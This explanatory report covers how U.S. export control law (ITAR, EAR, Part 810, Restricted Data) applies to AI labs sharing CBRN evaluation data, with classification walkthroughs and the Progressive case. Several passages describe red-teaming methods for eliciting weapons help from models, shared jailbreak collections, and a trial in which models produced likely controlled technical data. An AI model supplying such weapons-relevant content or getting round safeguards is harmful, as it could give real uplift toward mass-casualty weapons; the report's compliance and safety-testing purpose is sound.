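# Sharing CBRN Evaluation Data Between AI Labs Under Export Control Law

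## What CBRN evaluation data is and why the law reaches it

A CBRN evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, run such tests before they release a new one. The evaluation data are everything the test uses or produces: prompts, answer keys, scoring rubrics, transcripts of the model's replies, scores and reports. United States export control law governs the transfer of sensitive goods and information to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Because some evaluation data describe how to produce dangerous things, the law can apply to them much as it applies to an engineering drawing.

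Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models frequently exceeded human experts in biology, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). The labs responded by testing their models more closely, which generates more of the kind of material that export law covers.

### What an evaluation uses and produces

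The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, divides biological evaluations into three main methods: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Each method produces different files.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a lab can put to any model. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the scientific literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The VCT, a virology test, has 322 scenario questions that PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical laboratory know-how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives both figures. A benchmark's files are the prompts, the answer key and, for open-ended questions, a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. Running the benchmark adds the model's answers and an accuracy score. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks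 of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's team tested two of the company's models on four such datasets, and the newer model scored higher on all four. One dataset consisted of proxy questions, which test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge so that nobody has to write down the hazardous knowledge itself.

In red-teaming, specialists play an adversary and try, over many turns, to get harmful help from the model. Bloomfield and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's account of its own practice, list multistep tasks that the model carries out with some independence, short-answer questions about biological weapons, exercises on harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones, and long conversations about weapon ideas. The main product is the transcript, and nobody knows beforehand what it will contain. The testers also record how easily they got round the model's safeguards.

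In a controlled study, usually called an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results measures the uplift. The data include the participants' work, the graders' marks and a profile of each participant's training.

All three methods also come with other documents. A threat model sets out who might misuse the system and by what steps. Elicitation notes record how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and a final report interprets the results. The files from an evaluation differ greatly in how much sensitive information they reveal. A percentage score contains no biology, whereas the answer key to a test of hazardous knowledge contains correct answers that an expert has checked. A lawyer therefore needs to review each file separately instead of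 deciding whether the evaluation as a whole can be shared.

### Why labs share it, and who handles it

The first reason to share is to compare results. A score means little unless another model has been tested on the same questions under the same conditions, but evaluators often disclose few details of how they ran their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief, argues that fuller disclosure lets other researchers replicate and compare studies and judge which methods work.

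Expertise is also scarce. Few people can write or grade a question on advanced virology, and many leading biosecurity specialists are citizens of Canada, the United Kingdom or European Union countries. If every lab builds a private test, they all pay people from the same small pool to do similar work. A shared question set would spread that cost, and the Forum's brief acknowledges that evaluators may share proprietary datasets with one another through trusted networks.

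Some sharing already happens. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include CBRN capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's executive director (Meserole 2026). According to the Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the firms had exchanged material ranging from collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) to safety protocols.

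Labs also share evaluation data with organizations that aren't their competitors. They hire outside evaluators such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and they work with government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). A single answer key might pass from a lab employee to a contractor, then to a British official, and then to a second lab. Any of those people, including the lab's own employee, may be a foreign national.

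### The two regimes and their agencies

Two sets of U.S. rules matter most. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern defense articles (military goods on the U.S. Munitions List), defense services and related information. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover a much wider range of goods, software and technology. Both agencies write rules, issue licenses and interpret their own lists. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have jurisdiction over certain nuclear exports, according to BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*.

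The EAR calls the information it controls "technology", meaning information for the development, production or use of an item. The ITAR's equivalent is "technical data", which covers information required to design, produce or operate a defense article. Unpublished methods for producing certain pathogens and toxins can fall under the EAR, while information about biological agents designed or modified for military purposes falls under the ITAR. In this report, "controlled information" means any information, under either regime, whose export needs a license or other authorization for at least some recipients.

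Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a compliance guide from a U.S. national laboratory, says that sending controlled information abroad is an export, and so is disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export. This can happen in a conversation or over a shared screen. The rules distinguish U.S. persons from foreign persons. As a working definition, Boston College's *Key Definitions* counts as U.S. persons U.S. citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and other protected individuals, and organizations incorporated under U.S. law, though it warns that the details vary between regulations. Everyone else is a foreign person.

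Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both regimes define controlled information by its content and function, regardless of who wrote it, so machine-written text can qualify. The article reports a trial in which the Law Reform Institute, a policy organization, asked publicly available models from four leading U.S. developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. An expert who had previously analyzed such classifications for DDTC assessed the answers. Every model produced text that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defense article. The trial was a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check the answers' accuracy, and the assessment was the expert's, not DDTC's. It is still good evidence that a red-team transcript can contain controlled information that no tester typed in.

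It is harder to say how often real evaluation data are controlled. Bloomfield and colleagues write throughout that transfers "may" need authorization, and two of the three work at the Law Reform Institute, so their analysis is not independent of the trial. The labs also consider the question unsettled. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for BIS and DDTC either to issue general authorizations for CBRN safety work or to confirm that labs need none. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a lab that misjudges a file in good faith can still owe a penalty. Informal advice is not getting easier to obtain, either. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

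### Two meanings of "dual-use"

AI safety researchers and export lawyers use the word "dual-use" differently. In AI safety, it describes a capability that can be used for both benefit and harm, and whether a capability fits that description is a matter of judgment. For example, a model that can troubleshoot a failed laboratory experiment helps a vaccine researcher and might also help a poisoner. The Frontier Model Forum calls frontier AI capabilities "often dual-use" in this sense.

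In export law, "dual-use" describes an item. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the regulations, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as terrorism, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. Fracking equipment and specialized radios are on the control lists for this reason. Under the same section, the EAR also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the ITAR.

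This confusion can lead a safety team to call a dataset "dual-use" because it looks dangerous, even though every line comes from published papers and the EAR do not apply. The team may also miss that a production protocol concerns a listed item because the protocol looks routine.

A dataset that falls under the dual-use rules may still be legal to share. "Subject to the EAR" means that BIS has authority over the item, not that a transfer is forbidden or even needs a license. The EAR starts by covering all items in the United States and all U.S.-origin items wherever they are, so a dataset that an American lab has sent to London can remain subject to the EAR on a British server. Most of the work is then in determining whether the item needs a license for the intended recipient.

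### Three legal positions

For any one transfer, a file is in one of three positions under the EAR.

CBRN evaluation data may be outside the EAR altogether. The scope rule, as BIS publishes it, excludes qualifying published information and the results of fundamental research, as well as information that does not meet the definition of "technology". A bare accuracy score would normally be excluded because it does not meet that definition. The rule also excludes items that another agency controls exclusively, so information outside the EAR may still be controlled. ITAR technical data, for example, are outside the EAR but subject to stricter rules.

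The file may instead be subject to the EAR but need no license for this recipient. This happens when the technology is on BIS's Commerce Control List but the list requires no license for the recipient's country. EAR99 items, which are subject to the EAR but not on the list, usually need no license either. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the intended use alone can create a license requirement if the exporter knows of a prohibited use or a high probability of one. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense if the use turns out to be prohibited.

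Finally, the transfer may need a license, unless one of the regulations' exceptions takes its place.

Suppose an American lab holds an unpublished answer key with production details for a listed toxin. Suppose also that the key is biological technology that can be sent without a BIS license to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. The lab emails the file to a Canadian specialist in Ottawa. The file is subject to the EAR, but the email needs no license because Canada is a member. The next day, an employee in San Francisco shows the same file to a colleague who is a South African citizen on a work visa. South Africa is not a member, so the lab probably needs authorization from BIS, even though the file never left the building. If that colleague held a green card, there would be no export. If the recipient were a Russian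 national in Russia, the law might prohibit the transfer outright. Because the rules depend on the recipient, a lab that marks the file "cleared" also needs to record who it is cleared for.

The ITAR have almost no equivalent of the middle position. Nearly every export of technical data to a foreign person needs DDTC's authorization, and the exemptions for close allies do not cover controlled information about biological agents. But under the current text of *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* in the eCFR, passing technical data from a person in the United States to a U.S. person in the United States is not an export. Two American labs can therefore exchange ITAR-controlled evaluation data without a license, as long as only U.S. persons can open the files.

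### Four labels that do not mean the same thing

A file can be classified, export-controlled, hazardous or commercially confidential, and any one of these descriptions can apply without the others. Each has a different origin, though people who handle sensitive files tend to treat them as the same.

| Label | Where it comes from | A file that carries only this label |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | A government decision to protect national security information | An intelligence memo naming the informant who reported a foreign group's interest in chatbots |
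| Export-controlled | The content of the information, measured against the ITAR or the EAR | The Air Force's unclassified, unpublished repair procedure for a fighter jet's landing gear |
| Hazardous | An expert judgment that the information could help someone cause serious harm | A journal article, free to read online, with methods that a malicious reader could misuse |
| Commercially confidential | The owner's choice, often backed by a contract | The day rates in a lab's agreement with an outside evaluator |

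Export control is the easiest of the four to miss because it applies as soon as content meets the definition, even if no official has marked the document and a model generated the content in an unattended test run. Classification normally requires an official's decision, except for Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act classifies no matter who produced it.

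Keeping information confidential can also bring it under export control. Berkeley Lab warns its researchers that if they sign a nondisclosure agreement, their work can lose its status as fundamental research and become subject to export control. Similarly, an AI lab that keeps its test questions secret for commercial reasons loses the exclusion for published information.

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers show how much two of the labels can differ. They sort evaluation data by hazard. High-level findings go to the public, detailed methods and full threat models go to trusted networks, and private datasets and specific model vulnerabilities go only to the few parties who need them. The trusted networks include government agencies, other developers, researchers and key vendors, and the brief sets no nationality condition. A British virologist may be an intended reader of the middle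 tier but is a foreign person under the ITAR, so the lab needs authorization before sending them technical data.

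## Classifying chemical and biological items under the ITAR and the EAR

To classify a file, a lab compares it with the ITAR and EAR control lists and records which entry, if any, covers it. The result determines which agency has authority over the file and which recipients need a license. Most entries on both lists describe physical items such as organisms, chemicals, and equipment. An answer key is text, so the reviewer has to identify the item it concerns and decide whether the text relates closely enough to making or using that item to count as controlled information.

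### The order of review

The review starts with the ITAR. Under 22 CFR 120.11, as the State Department reorganized it in 2022, the reviewer uses an item's general characteristics to find the likely category of the U.S. Munitions List, then tries to match the item to a specific entry. An entry that names the item takes priority over a catch-all. If nothing on the Munitions List fits, the reviewer turns to the Commerce Control List. The order matters because the ITAR take precedence over the EAR. When a company argued in 2025 that Commerce would also regulate certain underwater vessels, the State Department replied that items on the Munitions List are not subject to the EAR unless the ITAR specifically provide for it.

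Under a note to section 120.3, the intended use of an item after export, whether military or civilian, does not by itself decide whether the ITAR apply. An answer key written to prevent weapons development is therefore classified the same way as one written for any other reason.

A controlled paragraph pasted into a long, otherwise harmless evaluation report most likely remains controlled under the ITAR. A defense article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into a larger product, and the definition of "defense article" includes technical data.

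### What makes an agent a defense article

Category XIV of the Munitions List covers toxicological agents and associated equipment. Its current text combines a 2016 rewrite with amendments that took effect on September 15, 2025. Two ITAR rules from September 2026 concern underwater vehicles and license-denial policy, according to the trade-law site that published Wise, Leonard and Schlegel's *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR*.

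A chemical's name is often enough to classify it. The nerve agents, blister agents, incapacitating agents and precursors listed in Category XIV are defense articles whether or not anyone has adapted them for a weapon. An unlisted chemical warfare agent becomes a defense article if it is "adapted for use in war", meaning that someone has modified or selected it to cause more casualties or damage. Notes to the category exclude some toxic industrial chemicals, such as chlorine, and certain finished medicines.

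The list of named chemicals also changes. In January 2025 the State Department announced that it was adding a constituent of the defoliant Agent Orange, as well as nerve agents to match changes to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaty's lists of chemicals. A lab that classified an answer key on one of the added chemicals before the change took effect has to classify it again, even if the answer key is unchanged.

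Whether a pathogen or toxin falls under the ITAR or the EAR depends on how it has been modified or processed, as well as on which agent it is. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) aimed to draw a "bright line" between the two lists by controlling only weaponized strains under the ITAR. An agent in one of twelve named entries is a defense article if it has a genetic modification that is not found in nature and is known or reasonably expected to help it persist in the environment or defeat detection, protection, immunity or treatment. A wider set of agents from the Commerce Control List are defense articles if they have been physically processed in specified ways that are known or reasonably expected to have similar effects or to help the agent disperse. Strains too weakened to cause disease fall outside both tests. A pathogen that has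 been neither modified nor processed in these ways stays on the Commerce Control List, however dangerous it is.

Researchers who commented on the draft objected that they do not normally test for these properties. The Department of State responded by limiting the rule to effects that are known or reasonably expected. It rejected a proposal to consider the research's purpose because it wanted to avoid controls based on intent. It also refused to exempt work funded by the National Institutes of Health.

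The department also declined to adopt the exclusions of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens domestically, although the twelve entries came from that program's top tier. A biosafety officer's approval therefore does not determine whether export controls apply.

Some of the other entries depend on who funded the item. Category XIV covers modeling and simulation tools for the design, development or use of chemical or biological weapons if the Defense Department funded them through a contract or other means. Its examples are military programs that estimate the effects of an attack. A lab that builds a simulated attack-planning task with Defense Department money should check this entry, though its lawyers could reasonably argue that a test environment is not a weapons-modeling tool. The entry would not cover the same software if the lab built it with its own money.

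### Technical data

Category XIV also covers technical data "directly related" to its agents and equipment. The definition of technical data is now in section 120.33, but older compliance guides cite section 120.10, where it was before the 2022 reorganization. The State Department followed that reorganization with a final rule in February 2023.

Technical data means information "required" to design, develop, produce, test, operate, maintain or modify a defense article. It can take any form, including instructions, photographs and plans. The definition also includes classified information about defense articles, information covered by an invention secrecy order, and directly related software.

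The ITAR's definition of technical data excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", public-domain information, basic marketing information on function or purpose, and general system descriptions.

The list of activities is long, so information that is useful only for testing or modifying a weaponized agent can qualify. But the ITAR's list of definitions does not include "required". A cautious lawyer might apply the word to anything a person would need to know for the task, while another might use the EAR's narrower meaning and count only what is distinctive to the weapon. Much of the material in a typical benchmark would qualify under the first reading but not the second.

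### The Commerce Control List entries

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the type of item, with C for materials and E for technology. These entries matter most for chemical and biological evaluation data:

| ECCN | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1C350 | Chemicals that can serve as precursors for toxic agents |
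| 1C351 | Human and animal pathogens, and toxins |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and genetically modified organisms |
| 1C354 | Plant pathogens |
| 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing items in the entries above, among others |
| 1E351 | Technology for disposing of those items |

The C entries cover materials, not documents. BIS defines microorganisms as bacteria, viruses and similar organisms in live cultures or in material deliberately inoculated with them. A file about a pathogen is on the list only if a technology entry, usually 1E001, covers it.

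That entry covers development and production, and BIS defines production to include every stage from product engineering to testing and quality assurance. The definition was plainly written for factories. For a pathogen, it probably covers growing the organism and checking the result, but it is less clear whether it covers ordinary laboratory work with an existing culture.

Most of the C entries trace to the Australia Group. Its 42 member states and the European Union agree on common control lists and on guidelines for responsible transfers, as Brockmann and Héau explain in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (2025). Each participant then puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

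Much of the content of EAR entries 1C350, 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354 comes from the Australia Group's lists. A pathogen in 1C351 will therefore usually appear on the British and Canadian lists too, and these shared lists are part of the reason the EAR treat member countries more leniently. A lab still has to check the American entry, because the group's lists bind an exporter only once a government has adopted them.

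### What "required" leaves out

Much of the information about a listed pathogen is uncontrolled, even if unpublished. The rule on technology for listed items, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, covers only what is "required" for their development, production or use. BIS defines required technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

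BIS illustrates this with a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Technologies A, B and C let a manufacturer reach at most 399 MHz. Adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the manufacturer uses all five.

BIS's reasoning can also be applied to a laboratory protocol. Suppose a protocol for growing a listed bacterium has ten steps, and nine are identical for a harmless relative. Under that reasoning, the nine shared steps are not required technology, but the tenth probably is.

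The comparison is imperfect because a pathogen entry has no threshold like 400 MHz. A note to the definition addresses such entries, using the example of an aircraft "for military use". Any technology peculiar to making that aircraft counts as required, regardless of its significance. By analogy, a small practical tip could be controlled if it applies only to the listed organism. Different products can also share required technology under the definition, so a lab cannot establish that a step falls outside it just by showing that the step has some other use.

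Under another note, technology required to make a part that is subject to the EAR stays under the EAR even when the part goes into an ITAR-controlled aircraft. The same logic suggests that information on growing an ordinary strain belongs under the EAR even though someone could later weaponize the strain, while information on the weaponizing step belongs under the ITAR. BIS's examples here involve electronics and aircraft, so applying them to biology takes judgment. Brockmann and Héau note that classifying physical goods usually means comparing specifications with listed parameters, but deciding whether controls apply to technology is often particularly difficult.

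### Sorting five items

Suppose an American lab is preparing a biology benchmark and wants to classify five items before a foreign contractor joins the project. All five concern an unmodified pathogen in 1C351, and the lab has not published any of the material itself.

A question about which organ the disease attacks tests a textbook fact and is uncontrolled. The ITAR excludes general principles that are "commonly taught", and the fact is not "required" under the EAR because knowing it does not help anyone produce the organism. Lawyers could disagree about material from an advanced textbook. A detailed procedure is not a general principle, even if a graduate course teaches it, so the lab would have to rely on the exclusion for published information.

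A troubleshooting question describes a failed culture and asks for the likely cause. The EAR apply rather than the ITAR because the strain is unmodified, and the classification depends on the terms "required" and "production". If the fault is general, such as contaminated equipment, the answer would be the same for a harmless organism, so the question is probably uncontrolled. The aircraft example suggests that the question is controlled if the fault arises only with the listed pathogen.

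Lawyers could also dispute whether fixing a failed culture is part of production, which includes testing and quality assurance, or is ordinary laboratory use. An evaluation question that lists symptoms of failure may be less sensitive than its answer, because the symptoms may reveal nothing distinctive while the answer gives the remedy. The lab can classify questions and answers separately if it stores them separately.

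**An expert's unpublished answer key.** This key sets out a working production method and is the most likely of the five to need a license for some recipients. Control again depends on whether the information is "required," and an expert has probably included the details peculiar to the organism. If the key also explained how to give the pathogen one of the enhancements in Category XIV, that part would be ITAR technical data. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly treat prompts meant to elicit a toxin production protocol as potentially EAR-controlled, and testing protocols that reveal how to weaponize a bacterium as potentially ITAR-controlled.

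A lawyer could argue that inaccurate information is not controlled, because a method that does not work cannot be "required" to produce anything. That argument may help with a transcript full of a model's mistakes, but it is weak for an answer key that an expert has checked. Another point of dispute is whether a modified strain must already exist for information about it to be controlled. The ITAR definition covers information required for "design" and "development", which suggests that the strain need not exist yet.

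**A rubric that ranks production routes** gives more marks for choosing one route over another but contains no laboratory steps. It is the hardest of the five to classify. The lab's lawyer could say that nobody can produce a pathogen from a ranking, so the ranking is not "peculiarly responsible" for the result. A government lawyer could answer that choosing a workable route is part of development, and that an expert's ranking saves the reader from failed attempts.

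Whether the rubric counts as technology under the EAR may depend on its explanations. A rubric that only ranks the routes looks like a general description, but one that explains why one route fails and how another avoids the problem looks much more like technology. If the routes led to a weaponized strain, lawyers would have a similar argument under the ITAR over whether the rubric was a "general system description" or information required for development.

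A table showing that a model answered 61 percent of questions correctly contains nothing "required" for production, so it is uncontrolled under either regime. Lawyers have little to disagree about unless the table contains more than scores. Row labels that reproduce the questions, or comments that quote the model's answers, need the same review as the original questions and answers. A breakdown showing which tasks the model handles best might be hazardous to publish, but it would not explain how to perform them.

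The results change if the subject is a nerve agent named in Category XIV. The agent is a defense article even without modification, so the lab must first assess the troubleshooting question, the answer key and the rubric under the ITAR. It cannot rely on the EAR's definition of "required", and a troubleshooting question that was probably uncontrolled for a pathogen is much harder to classify for a nerve agent.

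### What each error costs

A lab can classify an item too strictly as well as too loosely. Suppose it marks the answer key for the unmodified pathogen as ITAR technical data to be safe. A Canadian virologist on the team then loses access while the lab seeks authorization from DDTC, even though the EAR might have allowed the disclosure without a license. Bloomfield and colleagues write that authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish evaluations in weeks. The lab might go ahead with only U.S. persons and miss a dangerous capability that the virologist would have recognized.

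If the key concerns a weaponized strain but the lab labels it EAR technology, the lab makes an unauthorized ITAR export when the virologist opens the file. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of significant civil and criminal penalties. The State Department says that people convicted of export crimes are also generally ineligible under the ITAR to take part in regulated activities afterward. The lab cannot undo the disclosure once the virologist has read the file.

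Compliance staff have a reason to choose the stricter label whenever they are unsure, because the lab and its staff face the penalties for a violation, while the public suffers much of the harm from a poor evaluation. Dividing the files is usually better. If six questions out of 300 contain controlled information, the lab can move those six, with their answers and transcripts, into a restricted folder and leave the rest open to the whole team.

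### Asking the government

When a lab cannot tell whether the Munitions List covers an item, it can ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination. The lab submits Form DS-4076 electronically and does not have to register with DDTC first. The State Department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, and other agencies or industry where appropriate. For most requests, it considers the item's form, fit, function and performance, and its history of design, development and use.

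DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. If it has not reached a final decision after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster handling, but the rule sets no deadline for that decision. An applicant who disagrees with the result can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to reply in writing, and then to the Assistant Secretary.

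If the State Department determines that the ITAR do not apply to an item, the lab still has to find the right entry on the Commerce Control List, and it can ask BIS for a formal classification if the entry is unclear. The State Department may instead decide that the item gives a critical military or intelligence advantage and place it in ITAR Category XXI, which holds items that no other category describes yet.

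The procedure suits a finished product better than a running evaluation. "Form" and "fit" don't make sense for a rubric the way they do for a valve, and a red-teaming exercise can produce hundreds of new transcripts while DDTC is considering one. A lab would benefit most from submitting something stable that it plans to reuse, such as a benchmark's answer key.

A lab can ask DDTC for an advisory opinion on the meaning of the ITAR if its question is more general, such as whether a ranking without laboratory steps can be technical data. The opinion does not authorize an export or bind the department to grant a license. While either request is pending, the cautious course is to treat the item as ITAR-controlled and let only U.S. persons open it.

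## Nuclear and radiological items

Letting only U.S. persons open a file is a sensible precaution for suspected ITAR technical data, but it does not work for Restricted Data, because U.S. citizens also need a clearance to see nuclear weapons secrets. A lab with nuclear or radiological evaluation data therefore needs to check, before it turns to the ITAR and EAR lists, whether the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies the information and, if not, whether the Energy Department controls it as civil nuclear technology.

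### Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret". According to a passage quoted in a New York Law Journal column, Congress wanted to prevent disclosure of information before the government "had the opportunity to assess its importance".

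The Energy Department's classification rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, which would include an AI lab that did. The rules presume that new information within the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, though without details.

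A lab that found a worrying answer in a transcript could argue that the answer is not Restricted Data until the Secretary signs. The government could reply that the presumption already applies. The cautious course is to follow the handling rule, which requires the holder to protect the material at the highest classification level it might have until an authorized reviewer examines it. Most AI labs probably do not employ such a reviewer. Reviewers work from classification guides that the government gives only to people who need them, so a private lab has no full list of secrets to check its files against. The lab can ask the Director a general question, and the Director aims to answer within 60 days.

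The rules do give some public guidance. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data, and that basic science, general weapons effects and most information about civilian power reactors are unclassified. The presumption that information is unclassified does not cover uranium enrichment technology. Before classifying anything new, the Director must consider how widely known it is and whether it would help terrorists or another country build a weapon. The Director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

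Unclassified facts can also become classified when they are compiled. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" may add enough value to justify classification. A benchmark with hundreds of nuclear questions could therefore be classified even if no single question is. A lab can often fix a biology benchmark by moving a few controlled questions into a restricted folder, but that may not help when the collection as a whole is classified.

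The U.S. Code's criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data apply to anyone who holds it "lawfully or unlawfully". FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data* lists a maximum of ten years in prison for disclosing it with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum for disclosure with intent to injure is life. These offenses depend on the discloser's state of mind, unlike civil export violations, for which liability is strict, so a lab that sends a transcript to another lab in good faith has some protection.

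The classification rules may be temporary. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule published in May, gave them a five-year expiry date that the Secretary can extend. The rule was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. Even if the classification rules expired, the definition of Restricted Data would remain, because it is in the Act.

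### Civil nuclear technology

A lab may need authorization before it shows even unclassified nuclear information to a foreign person. The Department of Energy's regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, covers technology and assistance for activities such as uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactor design and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, with answers from 2015 to 2019, explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately controls exports of nuclear equipment and material. Part 810 does not apply to exports that the Commission, the State Department or the Commerce Department has authorized. Some related items, including certain dual-use equipment, are on the ITAR or EAR lists instead, and the lab follows the usual export classification process for information about them.

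As under the ITAR, two labs in the United States can freely exchange unclassified reactor information if only U.S. persons have access to it. Part 810 also covers deemed exports, and the Department of Energy considers every citizenship and foreign permanent residence the recipient holds.

Many transfers have a general authorization, so the exporter does not need advance approval but must report to the Department of Energy within 30 days of starting. The general authorization covers 51 destinations, including Thailand, which the Secretary of Energy added in April 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). It excludes enrichment and reprocessing technology, which needs a specific authorization from the Secretary even if the recipient is in a closely allied country.

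The regulation exempts publicly available information. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* quotes the definition as information "generally accessible, without restriction, to the public". But the Department of Energy warns that an unpublished analysis of public information may still be controlled. For example, if an expert uses public filings about a reactor to write an answer key explaining how to improve its core, the key may need authorization.

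The result for a Canadian contractor would depend on the subject of the unpublished answer key:

| Subject | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Potential Restricted Data, so the lab should not share it with anyone who lacks authorized access |
| Unclassified enrichment technology | Specific authorization under Part 810 |
| Civilian reactor design | General authorization under Part 810, with a report |
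| Handling of a medical radiation source | Usually outside Part 810, but the lab still checks the EAR and the ITAR |

### Radiological topics

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material could come from a hospital or a factory and need not be special nuclear material. Information about the material will therefore often fall outside the definition of Restricted Data. Much of this information also falls outside Part 810, which excludes the production of medical isotopes when the process does not involve special nuclear material.

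The law is looser for radioactive sources because Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy provisions around nuclear weapons and the material needed to make them. Radioactive sources also have many civilian uses, and doctors and emergency workers need to know how to handle them. The classification rules presume that information solely about public health, worker safety or the environment is unclassified.

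A radiological question can still involve controlled information. Answering a question about sabotaging a reactor might require unpublished design information controlled under Part 810, and an intelligence report on a theft of radioactive material might be classified under the executive order on national security information.

### *United States v. Progressive*

The best-known test of whether information can be secret from its creation began in February 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He maintained that the information was already public. An editor asked the Energy Department to check the manuscript's technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish, and the government sued.

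The government argued that even public information could become dangerous when compiled, and that the article combined concepts nobody had disclosed together before. The magazine argued that a diligent reader could find everything in the article elsewhere, and that an order against publication would violate the First Amendment.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, district judge Warren (1979) granted the government a preliminary injunction. He accepted that some of the material had appeared in scattered public sources, but found that the article contained vital concepts "not found in the public realm". The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that he did not believe the design concepts were in the public literature or known to scientists outside the weapons programs. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a bomb, though he did not think it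 would let someone build one in a basement. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could be far worse than wrongly ruling against it.

The injunction was preliminary, so the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of success rather than win a full trial. The magazine appealed. After other publications printed the secret, the government dropped its effort to stop the article, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

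The case also left open whether the government can suppress a compilation made entirely of public facts. Warren did not have to decide that, because he found that some of the concepts were not public. He did not fully accept Morland's account that the article was built from open sources, though people often remember the case that way.

### Answers that a model composes from public texts

A language model can do some of what Morland did, selecting relevant facts from many documents and connecting them. Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the resulting answer could well be Restricted Data even if every source is public. In their view, the weights of an open model (the numerical values that anyone can download and run) might also be "born secret" if users could retrieve weapons information from them. With a closed model, the developer can filter the outputs,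 so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

They also doubt that good intentions would protect a developer. Once Warren had found the information dangerous, he seemed to take it as established that the magazine had "reason to believe" publication would cause harm. A court might reason the same way about a lab, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its own models. This argument is uncomfortable for safety teams, whose job includes publishing such warnings.

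Warren's remarks about Morland's skill also support their position. He credited Morland with recognizing which facts mattered and guessing well about the rest. A model could supply that skill to a reader who lacks it, so its answer might add more to the public texts than a bibliography would.

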